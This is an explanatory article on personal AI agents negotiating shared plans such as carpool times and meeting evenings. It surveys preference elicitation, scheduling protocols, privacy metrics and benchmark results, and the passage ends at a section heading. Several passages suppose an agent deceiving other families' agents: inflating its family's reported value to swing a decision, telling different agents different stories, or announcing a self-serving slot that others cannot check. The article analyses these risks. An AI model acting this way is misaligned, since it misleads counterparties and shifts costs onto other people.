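# Personal AI agents that negotiate shared plans for different users

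## What do several people's agents have to settle, and why is it hard?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person or family and has access to their private information, such as a calendar, an inbox or a bank card. When several people who each have an agent want to do something together, their agents must agree on one plan, for example when to meet, where to eat and how to split the bill. Research on the problem draws on economics, older work in automated scheduling and, since 2025, experiments with agents that run on large language models.

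A small example shows most of what makes agreeing on a shared plan hard. The Ames, Brandt and Costa families share a carpool. Each family has its own agent, and the three agents must choose one pick-up time from 4:30, 5:00 and 5:30. The table shows how much each time is worth to each family in dollars, which can be read as the most the family would pay to have the carpool at that time.

| Pick-up time | Ames | Brandt | Costa | Total |
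|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:30 | $12 | $0 | $2 | $14 |
| 5:00 | $6 | $7 | $4 | $17 |
| 5:30 | $0 | $5 | $8 | $13 |

The best time for the group is 5:00, although only Brandt ranks it first. Compared with 4:30, it costs Ames $6 but gains Brandt $7 and Costa $2. If the agents settle on 4:30, the families together get $3 less than they would under the best plan anyone could find with full information. That shortfall is the plan's excess cost. Adding up dollars is only one way to judge a plan, and it treats a dollar to Ames as equal to a dollar to Costa. In this case, 5:00 is also the best time for the worst-off family, which still gets $4, while each of the other times leaves some family with nothing.

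### Private columns, mixed interests, one shared time

Anyone with the whole table could pick 5:00 in seconds, but nobody has it. Ames's agent has the Ames column, in which 4:30 looks twice as good as 5:00, and nothing in that column hints that 4:30 is worthless to Brandt. (Even this flatters the agent. The Ames parents have probably never put a dollar figure on half an hour, so their agent has to work out its own column before it can negotiate over it.)

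If each agent names only its family's favourite, three different times get one vote each. Full rankings do better, because two of the three families prefer 5:00 to 4:30 and two prefer it to 5:30. But rankings leave out how much each family cares. If the driver cannot make 5:00, Brandt and Costa would outvote Ames to choose 5:30 over 4:30, even though 4:30 is worth a dollar more to the group. To avoid this, the agents must exchange something about how strong their families' preferences are, which a family may have good reason to keep private. Ames might need 4:30 because a parent has a hospital appointment at five, for example. The other agents could use the figure of $12 without knowing the reason for it.

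*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a scheduling test built around this condition. Each agent sees only its own calendar and cannot impose a solution on the others. The test was run on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the main version, five agents schedule five meetings, one after another, on calendars of 16 slots. Each meeting is much like the carpool and involves three of the five agents.

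The families' interests also conflict, though only in part. Every family gains something at 5:00, so all three have a reason to reach a deal. But Ames would gain $6 if the group moved to 4:30, and Costa would gain $4 if it moved to 5:30. An agent loyal to Ames therefore has a motive to hold out, or to make 5:00 sound worse for Ames than it is. Costa's agent has the same motive to push for 5:30, and if both hold out long enough, there may be no carpool. Splitting a fixed price can make the conflict sharper. In one of the two group tasks in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), assistants had to book lodging for travellers whose shares added up to the listed price, so one traveller could pay less only if another paid more.

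The agents must also record the same plan. If the Ames and Brandt agents write down 5:00 and the Costa agent writes down 5:30, a car will be waiting at the kerb while a child is still indoors. In Zou and colleagues' test, a meeting counts only if every participant's agent has put it in the same slot and all earlier meetings still match across calendars. The agents talk first, but each then submits its own calendar changes separately, so they can reach a deal in conversation and still fail to record it consistently.

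A plan for three people can also need the agreement of a fourth. Costa may already have a piano lesson at 5:00. Moving it would inconvenience Costa, which is called the displacement cost, and the piano teacher would have to accept the new time. Zou and colleagues account for this. An agent outside the meeting stays inactive until it receives a message, and may then move its own copy of an older appointment that conflicts with the meeting.

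### Several owners instead of one

Much of the published work on groups of AI agents covers an easier case, where all the agents work for one owner towards one goal. Coding tools now run teams of agents that share a task list and message one another. Paliskara and colleagues also cite OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which many agents produced together. Such agents can misunderstand one another or duplicate work, but none of them has a client who would gain if the other clients got less. The owner can also read everything, set the priorities and overrule any agent. If one person owned all three carpool agents, that person could plan the carpool by pasting the three columns into a single prompt.

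The families have no such owner. In the experiments of Paliskara and colleagues, each user likewise has a separate goal and the group has no built-in goal, but all the users draw on one resource. Hylak (2026) makes the same distinction in the commentary *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* It is about your agent talking to your boss's agent or your wife's agent, rather than one person's subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of its own task) talking among themselves.

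The difference also changes who can step in when something goes wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework commissioned by the Australian government, sorts deployments by the minimum shared governance that the agents can rely on. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can control the whole. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The framework is for organisations and does not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. By analogy, three families who use the same company's product are close to the federated case, with the company's terms as the agreed rules, while three families whose agents email one another are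 closer to the open case.

The *user* (economists say "principal") is the person or family that an agent represents. A *counterparty* is anyone with whom the plan must be agreed, so the Ames agent's counterparties are the Brandts, the Costas and their agents. Either a coordinator or a peer-to-peer team can produce the plan. A *coordinator* is a single agent that hears every user's request and decides for the whole group. In a *peer-to-peer team*, such as the carpool agents, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another.

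A coordinator has a strong case on performance. In the shared orders and bookings of *Worse Together*, it met a targeted user request about twice as often as teams of separate agents did. The paper's experiments used Qwen3.8-max, two versions of GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). But all three families would have to give the coordinator their columns, someone would have to run it, and each family would have to trust it not to favour another. A family that already trusts an agent with its calendar may see little reason to brief a second one. People also get separate agents by default when each of them signs up for a product alone.

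### How one agent reaches another

The simplest channel is an ordinary message. An agent with an email address or a phone number can write to another agent much as it would to a person, and it can include people who have no agent. The effect of a message depends on who else can read it. The scheduling test of Zou and colleagues offers private messages between two agents, a group chat for the participants in a meeting, and a group chat for every agent in the task. In the carpool, a private message lets Ames's agent tell Brandt's about the hospital appointment without telling Costa's, but private messages also let Ames's agent give the two agents different stories.

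Agents can also communicate through something they can all edit, such as a food cart, a booking or a calendar. One agent adds a dish and the others find it there. In the medical clinic setting of *Worse Together*, agents without a message channel could still pass on information through shared patient notes. But the shared object usually records a choice without the reasons or preferences behind it. A calendar can show that 5:00 is taken, but not whether Costa would mind moving the lesson. One agent can also undo what another has just done.

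The third channel is a protocol, a published format for messages between agents from different makers. The best-known is Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open software, two months later. An agent that supports it publishes an "agent card", a short machine-readable file with its name, skills and address. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, and both track the task's status, such as "working", "input required" or "completed", without having to open their memory or tools to each other. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, instead connects an agent to tools and data. One smaller scheme, Open Skill Index's *Claw-to-Claw (C2C)*, is an add-on file that lets agents register with a shared web service, exchange messages and plan meetups for their owners, who approve steps along the way.

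A protocol of this kind carries the question "can you do 5:00?" from one agent to another in a form that both can process, but it doesn't determine whether Ames's agent should accept or mention the $12. Ordinary access controls don't determine that either. In an example from Hylak, a roommate's agent asks whether anyone has bought dish soap lately. To answer, the other agent needs access to past orders, and the same access would let it answer a question about the most embarrassing thing its user ever bought. Because both questions require the same permission, the agent has to judge the request itself. Hylak expects that protection will have to move from fixed permissions into the model's own sense of what is appropriate. That would be a drawback for anyone who prefers security that doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

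### Consumer products in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, at least two consumer products let one user's agent deal directly with another's. One is Instinct, an assistant that people text, phone or email and that can carry out tasks for them, including sending emails and making bookings. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found it extremely good but was uneasy about the private data it could reach. Its founder, Noah Shinn, described how the agents work together in an interview that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026). If two people both have Instinct, either can ask for a meeting that week and the agents settle the time. What each agent may see depends on the relationship. A spouse's agent might see nearly everything, while a colleague's might see only free slots and emails about a joint project. Shinn also described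 six friends whose agents plan a weekly outing based on their free time and shared tastes. Once, the agents ordered a large Uber, planned a route that collected all six, and told each friend when to come downstairs. This resembles the Ames, Brandt and Costa problem, but it is a founder's anecdote, with no count of the plans that went wrong. At the start of October, Instinct was still invitation-only.

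The other is Folk, whose Crew feature comes with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. A user names a plan and some friends. The user's agent then contacts the friends' agents, merges everyone's calendars and constraints, and returns one recommendation. Each person must approve anything their own agent does for someone else. Folk promises that a user learns only whether a friend's agent did the job, not what it looked at, so the merging has to happen out of the users' sight.

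Some products work more like a coordinator. When two users of the scheduling agent Blockit want to meet, it reads both calendars and picks the time, according to *Blockit AI*, a description by its investor Sequoia Capital. Convos lets people build an agent and add it to a group chat, where it makes plans, splits bills and sends reminders for everyone.

Muse, Meta's personal agent, has had the most public success of the products named here. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) announced it on 8 September, at first only for the United States, where it soon became the top free iPhone app (Azhar, 2026, *Your agent, whose interests?*). By late November, adults in Britain could use it too (Cole, 2026, *Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access*). A separate control system allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it, or holds it for the user's approval. *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal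 AI agent* (Axios, 2026) covers those controls in some detail but mentions no direct link between one user's Muse and another's.

Existing links between agents work only within one company's product. Folk requires the friend to be on Folk already, Shinn's scheduling example assumes both people use Instinct, and Blockit's needs two Blockit users. If the Ames family used Instinct, the Brandts used Folk and the Costas used Muse, their agents would probably have to settle the carpool by ordinary message, with no agreed rules about what to ask, what to reveal or when a deal is final.

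## How does an agent learn what its family wants?

Economists call filling in the Ames column *preference elicitation*, which means finding out what a user wants through questions, past behaviour or stated rankings.

The easiest source to use is a rule the family has already stated, such as "never after six", but a rule usually identifies what is unacceptable without ranking the other options. The agent can learn more from past behaviour. If the Ames calendar shows a 4:30 pick-up every Tuesday for a year, the agent can infer that 4:30 suits the family. But a calendar records what people did under the constraints they had then, and the family may have chosen 4:30 because of a swimming class that ended in June. It also holds no evidence about times the family never tried. The agent can fill these gaps by asking, but that uses up the attention the family hoped to save by having an agent.

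### What to ask

To answer a value question, such as "What is 4:30 worth to you?", the Ames parents would have to come up with a dollar figure, $12, on the spot. A ranking question is easier, especially when it compares only two options. But if the agent asks "4:30 or 5:00?" and the parents choose 4:30, it can't tell whether they value 4:30 at $6 more or six cents more.

In a demand question, the agent puts a price on every option and asks the user which one they would take. Suppose the agent offers the Ames parents 4:30 at $8, 5:00 at $1 or 5:30 for nothing. They would be $4 better off with 4:30, $5 better off with 5:00 and no better off with 5:30, so they choose 5:00. The prices are imaginary and the parents have not said what any time is worth to them, but the agent now knows that 4:30 is worth at most $7 more to them than 5:00. Blum, Jackson and colleagues call the demand question powerful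 in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (2004). One answer compares the chosen option with all the others, but the user has to look through all the options to give it.

Language models also make it practical to ask a fourth kind of question, the open question. An agent might ask "What matters to you about pick-up?" and a family member might answer "early when I'm on call, otherwise I don't mind", which applies to many plans at once. A person or a system then has to turn that answer into numbers.

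### Ten choices make 1,024 plans

With three pick-up times, the agent could ask for all three values, but most shared plans involve more options. A weekend away for the families might involve ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to leave on Friday, bring the dog or rent a house with a garden. Each combination is a different plan, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. The value of one choice can depend on another (bringing the dog is fine if there is a garden), so a full report needs a separate value for each plan. One plan can serve as the zero point, which leaves 1,023 numbers per family. With thirty choices, each family would have to report more than a billion numbers.

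An agent cannot, in general, avoid this problem by asking better questions. In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) considered dividing L items among people who may value any combination of them in any way. They proved that a procedure that always finds the best division must, in the worst case, transmit at least 2ᴸ − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to describe one person's preferences completely. The bound holds even if everyone is truthful. A more general form of the result covers any choice among alternatives, including shared plans, as long as one party's preferences could be the mirror image of the other's.

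The carpool shows how the proof works. Suppose only Ames and Brandt share the ride. Ames values the three times at 12, 6 and 0, and Brandt at 0, 6 and 12, so every time totals $12 and any choice is fine. A second pair of families, with values of 12, 7, 0 and 0, 5, 12, also totals $12 at every time. If both pairs of agents exchanged the same messages, the messages would stay the same after the families swapped partners, because each agent's messages depend only on its own column and on what it has received. But the first Ames column with the second Brandt column gives totals of 12, 11 and 12, so 5:00 is the only wrong choice. The second Ames column with the first Brandt column gives 12, 13 and 12, so 5:00 is the only right one. The same messages cannot lead to both answers, so every distinct column needs its own sequence of messages. With 1,024 plans, a column has 1,023 numbers that can vary.

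Settling for a roughly good answer doesn't always keep the amount of communication manageable. When two bidders divide a set of items, giving everything to the one who values the whole set more secures at least half of the best possible value. Nisan and Segal showed that guaranteeing any more than half can take an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 40 items, they calculated 16 gigabytes, or 164 years of continuous typing.

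Agents need to communicate less when their families' values have a simple structure. If the values of the ten weekend choices simply add up, each family can report ten numbers, and the agents can settle each choice separately. Allowing every pair of choices to interact adds 45 numbers, and the total is still far below 1,023. For dividing items, Nisan and Segal found that communication also stays manageable when the items are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never lowers demand for another. If people merely get less out of each extra item the more they already have, which is a weaker condition, finding the exact best division again takes exponential communication. With L identical items, finding the exact best division takes L numbers, but a close approximation needs very little communication.

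These results are mostly about the worst case, and ordinary cases can be easier. In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm found that when an auctioneer asks selectively, the fraction of the full information it needs shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows. But the total grows so quickly that even a small fraction can still mean a lot of questions for a busy parent.

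### Language models that answer for the user

Two experiments from early 2025 put a language model between a person and a *mechanism*, a fixed rule that turns the parties' reports into a joint decision. The aim was to spare people from having to answer the questions.

*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) used auctions in which each bidder had a proxy that questioned the bidder and reported values to the auctioneer. Each auction offered six items, giving 64 possible bundles, and the 27 simulated bidders took part in groups of three. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini ran the new proxies. It also played the bidders, using written descriptions of their tastes.

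For comparison, the researchers ran an older kind of proxy without a language model, which asks value and demand questions and learns about one bundle at a time. With this proxy, the auction needed about ten exchanges with each bidder to reach 75% of the best possible total value. Letting a language model pick the questions made little difference. When the model also guessed the values of bundles it had not asked about, with each guess cut by a quarter to avoid overbidding, the auction needed four exchanges. Adding one open question at the start reduced that to two.

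The 75% mark is modest, since even the worst time in the carpool table, 5:30, yields $13 of a possible $17, or 76%. To get further, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid that starts with the model's guesses and gradually switches to the older method. It converged on the best outcome but took about ten more exchanges than the older proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly. They assumed truthful bidders throughout and left the effect of the model's errors to future work.

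*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to assign university courses. Some business schools ask students to fill in a form with a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses, and students make honest mistakes on it. In the paper's method, each student also writes a paragraph in ordinary language. A language model uses it to compare about 300 pairs of possible timetables on the student's behalf, and its answers are used to correct a statistical model of what the student values.

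When Llama 3.1 8B answered the comparisons, students received timetables worth 19.3% more to them than the form alone would have given them. When students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14.2%. Llama was right only about 72% of the time, which was enough because the training method tolerates noise. In tests with artificial answers of a set accuracy, 60% accuracy gave a gain of only about 4%, and 55% left students 14% worse off than the form alone. Llama's own accuracy fell to about 60% when it answered without a template for step-by-step reasoning, and its gain was then statistically indistinguishable from zero.

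These students were simulated too, and every course had unlimited places, so no student could gain at another's expense. The experiment therefore measured how well a system learns one person's wishes. The benefit also depended on how inaccurate the form was. When the researchers halved the setting that controls students' mistakes, the gain dropped to about 4% and was no longer significant. A family that already tells its agent clearly what it wants would presumably gain less as well. Both gpt-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models should do better. In a pilot, OpenAI's o1 got more than 80% of the comparisons right before the researchers stopped the trial because of the model's price.

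### An honest error of $4

In a shared plan, one agent's mistake about its own family can change the outcome for everybody. Suppose the Ames agent takes that year of 4:30 pick-ups as a sign of urgent need and reports a value of $16 for 4:30 instead of the true $12. The total for 4:30 rises from $14 to $18, which beats the $17 for 5:00, so the group picks 4:30. The true total for 4:30 is still $14, so the group loses $3 in value. The mistake leaves Ames better off and Brandt and Costa worse off.

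An error of $2 would have done no harm, because 5:00 leads 4:30 by $3. An error is harmless if it is smaller than the gap between the best plan and its rival, but the agent can't work out that gap from its own column. An error can also hurt the family whose agent makes it. If the Ames agent had overvalued 5:30 by $5, the group would have chosen 5:30, which is worth nothing to Ames.

The Ames agent could honestly estimate $16, or it could estimate $12 and report $16 to swing the decision. Brandt's agent sees only the number, so it cannot tell a lie from an honest error, and Brandt loses $7 either way. Asking the Ames parents one more question ("would you still want 4:30 if it cost you $14?") would expose an honest error. It would not stop a lie, which requires rules that make lying unprofitable. The two may also be distinguishable over many plans, because honest errors should fall in both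 directions unless something biases them, while lies favour the liar's preferred option.

### Wishes nobody volunteers

People planning a trip in a group chat rarely state all their preferences, and they often disagree. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 650 planning tasks built around this problem. One agent coordinates a group of two to six travellers, who are played by language models. Each traveller has a hidden table of about 23 wishes on average, each marked must, prefer, avoid or reject. The opening messages reveal one to three of these wishes. After that, travellers speak only when the agent addresses them or when something violates a strong preference.

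In 77% of the tasks, some wishes conflict. The agent may ask a traveller to give way, but must then work out from an ordinary reply whether the traveller has agreed. It may also split the group for part of the trip, but this lowers its score. The table shows four of the nine models tested.

| Model | Wishes recovered | Fairness | Valid plans | Conduct of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64% | 54 | 8% | 92 |
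| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 48 | 1% | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 31% | 52 | 7% | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30% | 45 | 12% | 62 |

Fairness is the worst-off traveller's score as a percentage of the best-off traveller's. A valid plan passes nine checks, including transport, lodging and timing. Another language model graded the process out of 100, on things such as how well the agent interacted with the group and handled conflicts.

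GPT-5.1 earned high marks for its conduct but missed more than two-thirds of what the travellers wanted, so a pleasant conversation is poor evidence that an agent has understood its users. It ran without extended reasoning, unlike the other three models, which may explain part of its gap to DeepSeek. DeepSeek may also have had an advantage because a smaller model from the same family played the travellers. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. The test allowed only one final plan, whereas real travellers could object to a draft, which is often how people discover what they want.

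### Agents that stand in for people

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) proposed judging an agent that speaks for someone in a discussion by the outcome the group reaches. A good representative can use different words from the person it speaks for, as long as it leads the group to an outcome that gives the participants the same expected payoffs as if that person had taken part.

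Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on records from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, a mediating model drafted a statement for the group, each person wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the statement. The researchers trained two sizes of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model, to write the critiques, then reran the revision with one or all of the human critiques replaced by model-written ones. The participants' estimated agreement with the final statement stayed about the same when trained models wrote the replacements, but fell clearly when untrained models did. Another model produced these estimates, and the participants were not asked again.

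In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model included this worry in its reply, but the smaller one left it out and replied only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances.

Replacing a single critique often made little difference to the final statement, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. A careless representative can therefore pass a test based on results if the group would have ignored the person anyway. Jarrett and colleagues intended their representatives for simulating group decisions and explicitly did not recommend them as substitutes for accountable people.

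*AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) gives every traveller an agent to represent them, and the agents work together as peers. Each agent starts with a written persona that includes the traveller's preferences and goals, so it doesn't have to learn them. The agents search for information, question one another and propose itineraries, and the others vote on each proposal. The meeting ends when every agent in turn says it is satisfied. Kikuta ran 50 invented meetings at each of three levels of conflict, with three agents per meeting, all running on Qwen3.5-9B.

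When preferences were aligned, every meeting reached consensus and 0.7% of participants were "victims", meaning they scored the final plan 4 or less out of 10. When preferences conflicted, 94% of meetings still reached consensus, but 11.3% of participants were victims. In one meeting, an agent called Elena had its proposals repeatedly rejected, gave in so that the meeting could end, and afterwards scored the plan 3. A model produced these scores from the persona, so they measure how well the plan fits a written description. Kikuta also suggests that a person could plan a trip with agents that represent absent friends. For the same reason, an agent's vote would be weak evidence that the friend would agree, particularly if somebody else wrote the description.

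When preferences were mixed or conflicting, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers more often than those from the first, probably because later speakers had already heard what the others objected to. Most of the first speakers' accepted proposals came after they had asked the others what they wanted.

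## How do agents with private calendars find a common time, and what does the search reveal?

Suppose the Ames, Brandt and Costa families want one evening together to plan the school term's driving, and each agent now knows its own family's column in the table. The table rates how hard each evening is to clear, from 0 for a free evening to 3 for one with something very hard to move. Brandt has a commitment on Tuesday that cannot move at all.

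| Evening | Ames | Brandt | Costa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 0 | impossible | 0 | impossible |
| Wednesday | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thursday | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Wednesday is the best evening overall, but in the Ames column it looks worse than Monday or Tuesday. The agents can find it only by exchanging messages, and almost any useful message reveals part of someone's schedule.

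### Meetings as variables and constraints

Computer scientists have studied meeting scheduling since the 1980s, often as a problem of variables and constraints, according to *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025). In *distributed constraint optimisation*, each agent controls some of the variables, and each constraint assigns penalties to combinations of values. The agents look for the values with the lowest total penalty, although none of them starts with all the constraints.

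*Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) gives a small example in which two agents each set a linked variable to 0 or 1. The penalty is 1 if both variables are 0, 2 if they differ, and zero if both are 1. If both agents start at 0, either one switching alone would raise the penalty to 2, but switching together would lower it to zero.

For the planning evening, each family's agent holds its own copy of the variable "which evening". A constraint between the families assigns an infinite cost if the copies differ. Constraints within each family contain the displacement costs and rule out double-booking. This layout keeps each family's private numbers within that family, so the agents reveal nothing before the search begins.

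If one computer had all the calendars, the search would be easy. In CalBench, a scheduling test by Zou and colleagues, any two of the five meetings share a participant, so each meeting needs its own slot. With 16 slots, there are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160 possible arrangements, which an ordinary solver can handle.

Most of these models leave out complications of real meetings. For example, a grandparent might stand in for a parent, or one guest might come only if another does. Renting concludes that, after decades of work, researchers are still not close to a system that takes most of the burden off people.

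### Three protocols and four evenings

Zou and colleagues programmed three older protocols to compare with language models. In each, the agents exchange only messages of a fixed form, and one participant's agent, here Ames's, is the initiator.

**IMAP** relies on full disclosure. Ames's agent asks the others to score how inconvenient each evening would be. Brandt's agent answers "3, impossible, 0, 1" and Costa's answers "2, 0, 0, 0". Ames's agent adds its own scores, picks the lowest total and announces Wednesday. This always finds the least inconvenient slot for the new meeting, as long as earlier meetings stay fixed, which IMAP assumes. But only Ames's agent has both lists, so the others cannot check its sum. If it announced Monday instead, Ames's score would fall by 2, the other families' combined score would rise by 5, and the other agents would see nothing wrong in the messages.

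In **SD-MAP**, agents exchange only proposals and replies. Ames's agent proposes one evening at a time, in calendar order, and the others reply "pending" (possible) or "impossible". When it proposes Monday, Brandt and Costa could both move their Monday plans, so their agents reply "pending" and the search stops, at a cost of 5. Because the agents don't exchange costs, nobody finds out that Wednesday would have had a cost 3 lower.

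SD-MAP can also displace an already scheduled meeting if that meeting would be easier to reschedule than the new one. In the version Zou and colleagues ran, the meeting with fewer participants counts as easier to reschedule, but every meeting in their test has three participants, so the rule can never apply.

**DSM**, short for distributed score-based multi-round, lets the initiator trade privacy against cost. Ames's agent offers a batch of evenings, starting with those that suit Ames best. The other agents score each one from 0 (impossible) to 11 (free), with lower scores for evenings that cost more to clear. Ames's agent then picks the best evening that everyone can do, or offers another batch. (DSM also has a points system meant to make honest scoring worthwhile.)

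The initiator's agent mainly has to choose how many evenings to offer at once. If each evening has probability *p* of suiting everyone, a batch of *L* evenings contains at least one that works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ. When *p* is one half, this probability is 50% for one evening, 75% for two and 94% for four. But the agent also counts a privacy penalty for every evening it offers. If the penalty is zero, it can offer all four evenings, and the group finds Wednesday. If the penalty is high, it offers only Monday and perhaps Tuesday, which are the free evenings in the Ames calendar, and the group settles on Monday. Zou and colleagues ran a broad version that offers up to 12 slots in a batch and a narrow version that offers at most two and gives up sooner.

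### Measuring what an observer learns

CalBench measures privacy with VPS, which began as a more general idea. In *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)*, Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues (2005) describe a person's private information as one state among several. If a meeting could be at 9:00 or 16:00, the person could be free at both times, at neither, only at 9:00, or only at 16:00. An observer assigns a probability to each of these four states, and the person decides how much they mind the observer having those beliefs. A vegetarian ordering lunch with colleagues, for example, may want them to be certain about the vegetarian's diet.

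Zou and colleagues use a simpler form that treats every slot alike. The observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that a given slot is possible for the other person. VPS is the sum, over all slots, of how far that belief has moved by the end of the round:

VPS = |b₁ − 0.5| + |b₂ − 0.5| + … + |bₙ − 0.5|

Under IMAP, Ames's agent learns that Brandt can do Monday, Wednesday and Thursday but not Tuesday. Its beliefs about Monday to Thursday move from 0.5 to 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the VPS is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Under SD-MAP, it learns only that Brandt can do Monday, and the VPS is 0.5. Brandt's agent also learns something, because people usually propose times they can make. The scoring rules count a proposal as strong but imperfect evidence, so the belief about Ames's Monday moves from 0.5 to 0.745, which adds 0.245.

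The formula doesn't count some disclosures that matter to people. Under IMAP, Ames's agent also learns that Brandt's Monday appointment is very hard to move, but the formula ignores this because it treats a cost of 3 and a cost of 0 alike, as "possible". The rules convert DSM's scores to beliefs by dividing by 11, so a score of 5 or 6 gives a belief close to 0.5 and counts as almost no disclosure, even though the observer learns more from it than from a plain yes.

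Maheswaran and colleagues found that, on many of their measures, the two distributed methods they tested lost more privacy than sending everything to one agent. In a distributed search, agents pass one another costs and running totals, and other agents can often work backwards from those numbers. In a centralised search with three agents, two of them send everything to the third. Each of the two loses all its privacy to one of its two possible observers, which counts as a loss of one half, and the central agent loses nothing. The average loss is (½ + ½ + 0) / 3, or one third.

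How much a distributed search reveals depends on the messages the agents send. Greenstadt and colleagues showed how information leaks in one method, where agents pass totals along a chain. If Brandt's agent knows when its meeting with Costa will be and what the meeting is worth, a total from Costa's agent reveals exactly how much Costa values that time. An agent further up the chain gets only a sum covering both families, which many different calendars could produce. Greenstadt and colleagues also tested three newer methods on problems with three or four agents and found that they protected privacy better.

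### Seven language models, 90 tasks

Zou and colleagues at Stanford released CalBench in May 2026. Half of its 90 tasks give every appointment the same displacement cost. The other half use costs of 1, 2 and 3, shown to the agents as 1, 10 and 100 because models in pilot runs tended to ignore the smaller differences. To build each task, a program hides a workable schedule in the calendars, then adds appointments around it, including some that cannot move. A solver with access to all the calendars computes the oracle solution, which is the schedule with the lowest total displacement cost.

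Each game had five models. Four were the same in every game, and the fifth was Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a model's score depends partly on which models it played with. The last three columns of the table cover tasks with varied costs, and lower numbers are better in all three.

| Model | Meetings booked, equal costs | Meetings booked, varied costs | Excess cost | Unfairness | VPS |
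|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83% | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93% | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |

Between 77% and 93% of meetings succeeded. With equal costs, the models also had similar excess cost (0.18 to 0.44) and unfairness (0.40 to 0.62). The differences between them were clearer when costs varied.

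If the group picks Monday for the planning evening instead of Wednesday, the oracle solution, Brandt's cost rises by 3, Costa's rises by 2 and Ames's falls by 2. Excess cost counts only the increases, so Brandt scores 3, Costa 2 and Ames 0. For unfairness, Zou and colleagues measure how far each agent's change is from the average change, which is 1 here. Ames therefore scores 3, Brandt 2 and Costa 1. Ames has the worst score even though its cost fell, because the measure treats a change below the average the same as one above it. Unfairness measures how evenly the group shares departures from the oracle solution, not how evenly it shares the burden, so everyone scores 0 if the group picks Wednesday, even though Ames does all the moving.

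Excess cost also leaves out meetings that were never booked. An agent displaces nothing for such a meeting, so failing to book it can make the agent's excess cost look low. This may make Llama look better than it was, since it had the lowest excess cost with varied costs but booked only 77% of its meetings. In games where an agent booked all of its meetings, Zou and colleagues found that Llama incurred some avoidable cost 42% of the time, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

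### More messages, same cost

Zou and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of messages agents sent and the cost of the slots they chose. With varied costs, Llama sent the fewest messages per meeting (3.2) and had the lowest excess cost. But DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Mini sent similar numbers, 3.2 and 3.4, and GPT-5.4 Mini's excess cost was about four times DeepSeek's. With equal costs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the most messages but did not get the lowest cost.

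A message lowers the cost only if it changes which slot the agents choose, and many messages don't. In an earlier set of 504 games, in which all the agents in a game ran on the same model, Zou and colleagues counted 36,858 private messages. About 18% were short confirmations such as "sounds good". Meetings that are hard to schedule probably also need more discussion and cost more anyway, which would hide some of the benefit of talking.

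In *MASBench*, Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of the conversation affects agents' success at scheduling. Five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute slot that suited all of them, and each task had only two to five such slots. When the agents chatted freely, they succeeded in 1% to 22.5% of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then gave them a structured record of which slots the group had proposed and rejected, and had them follow a fixed sequence of narrowing the search, proposing candidates and voting. Success rose to between 42% and 63.5%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the success rate rose from 17% to 62.5%, while the total length of the messages fell slightly. All four models were small or dated, so stronger ones may need less help.

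### Why GPT-5.4 Mini was discreet but unfair

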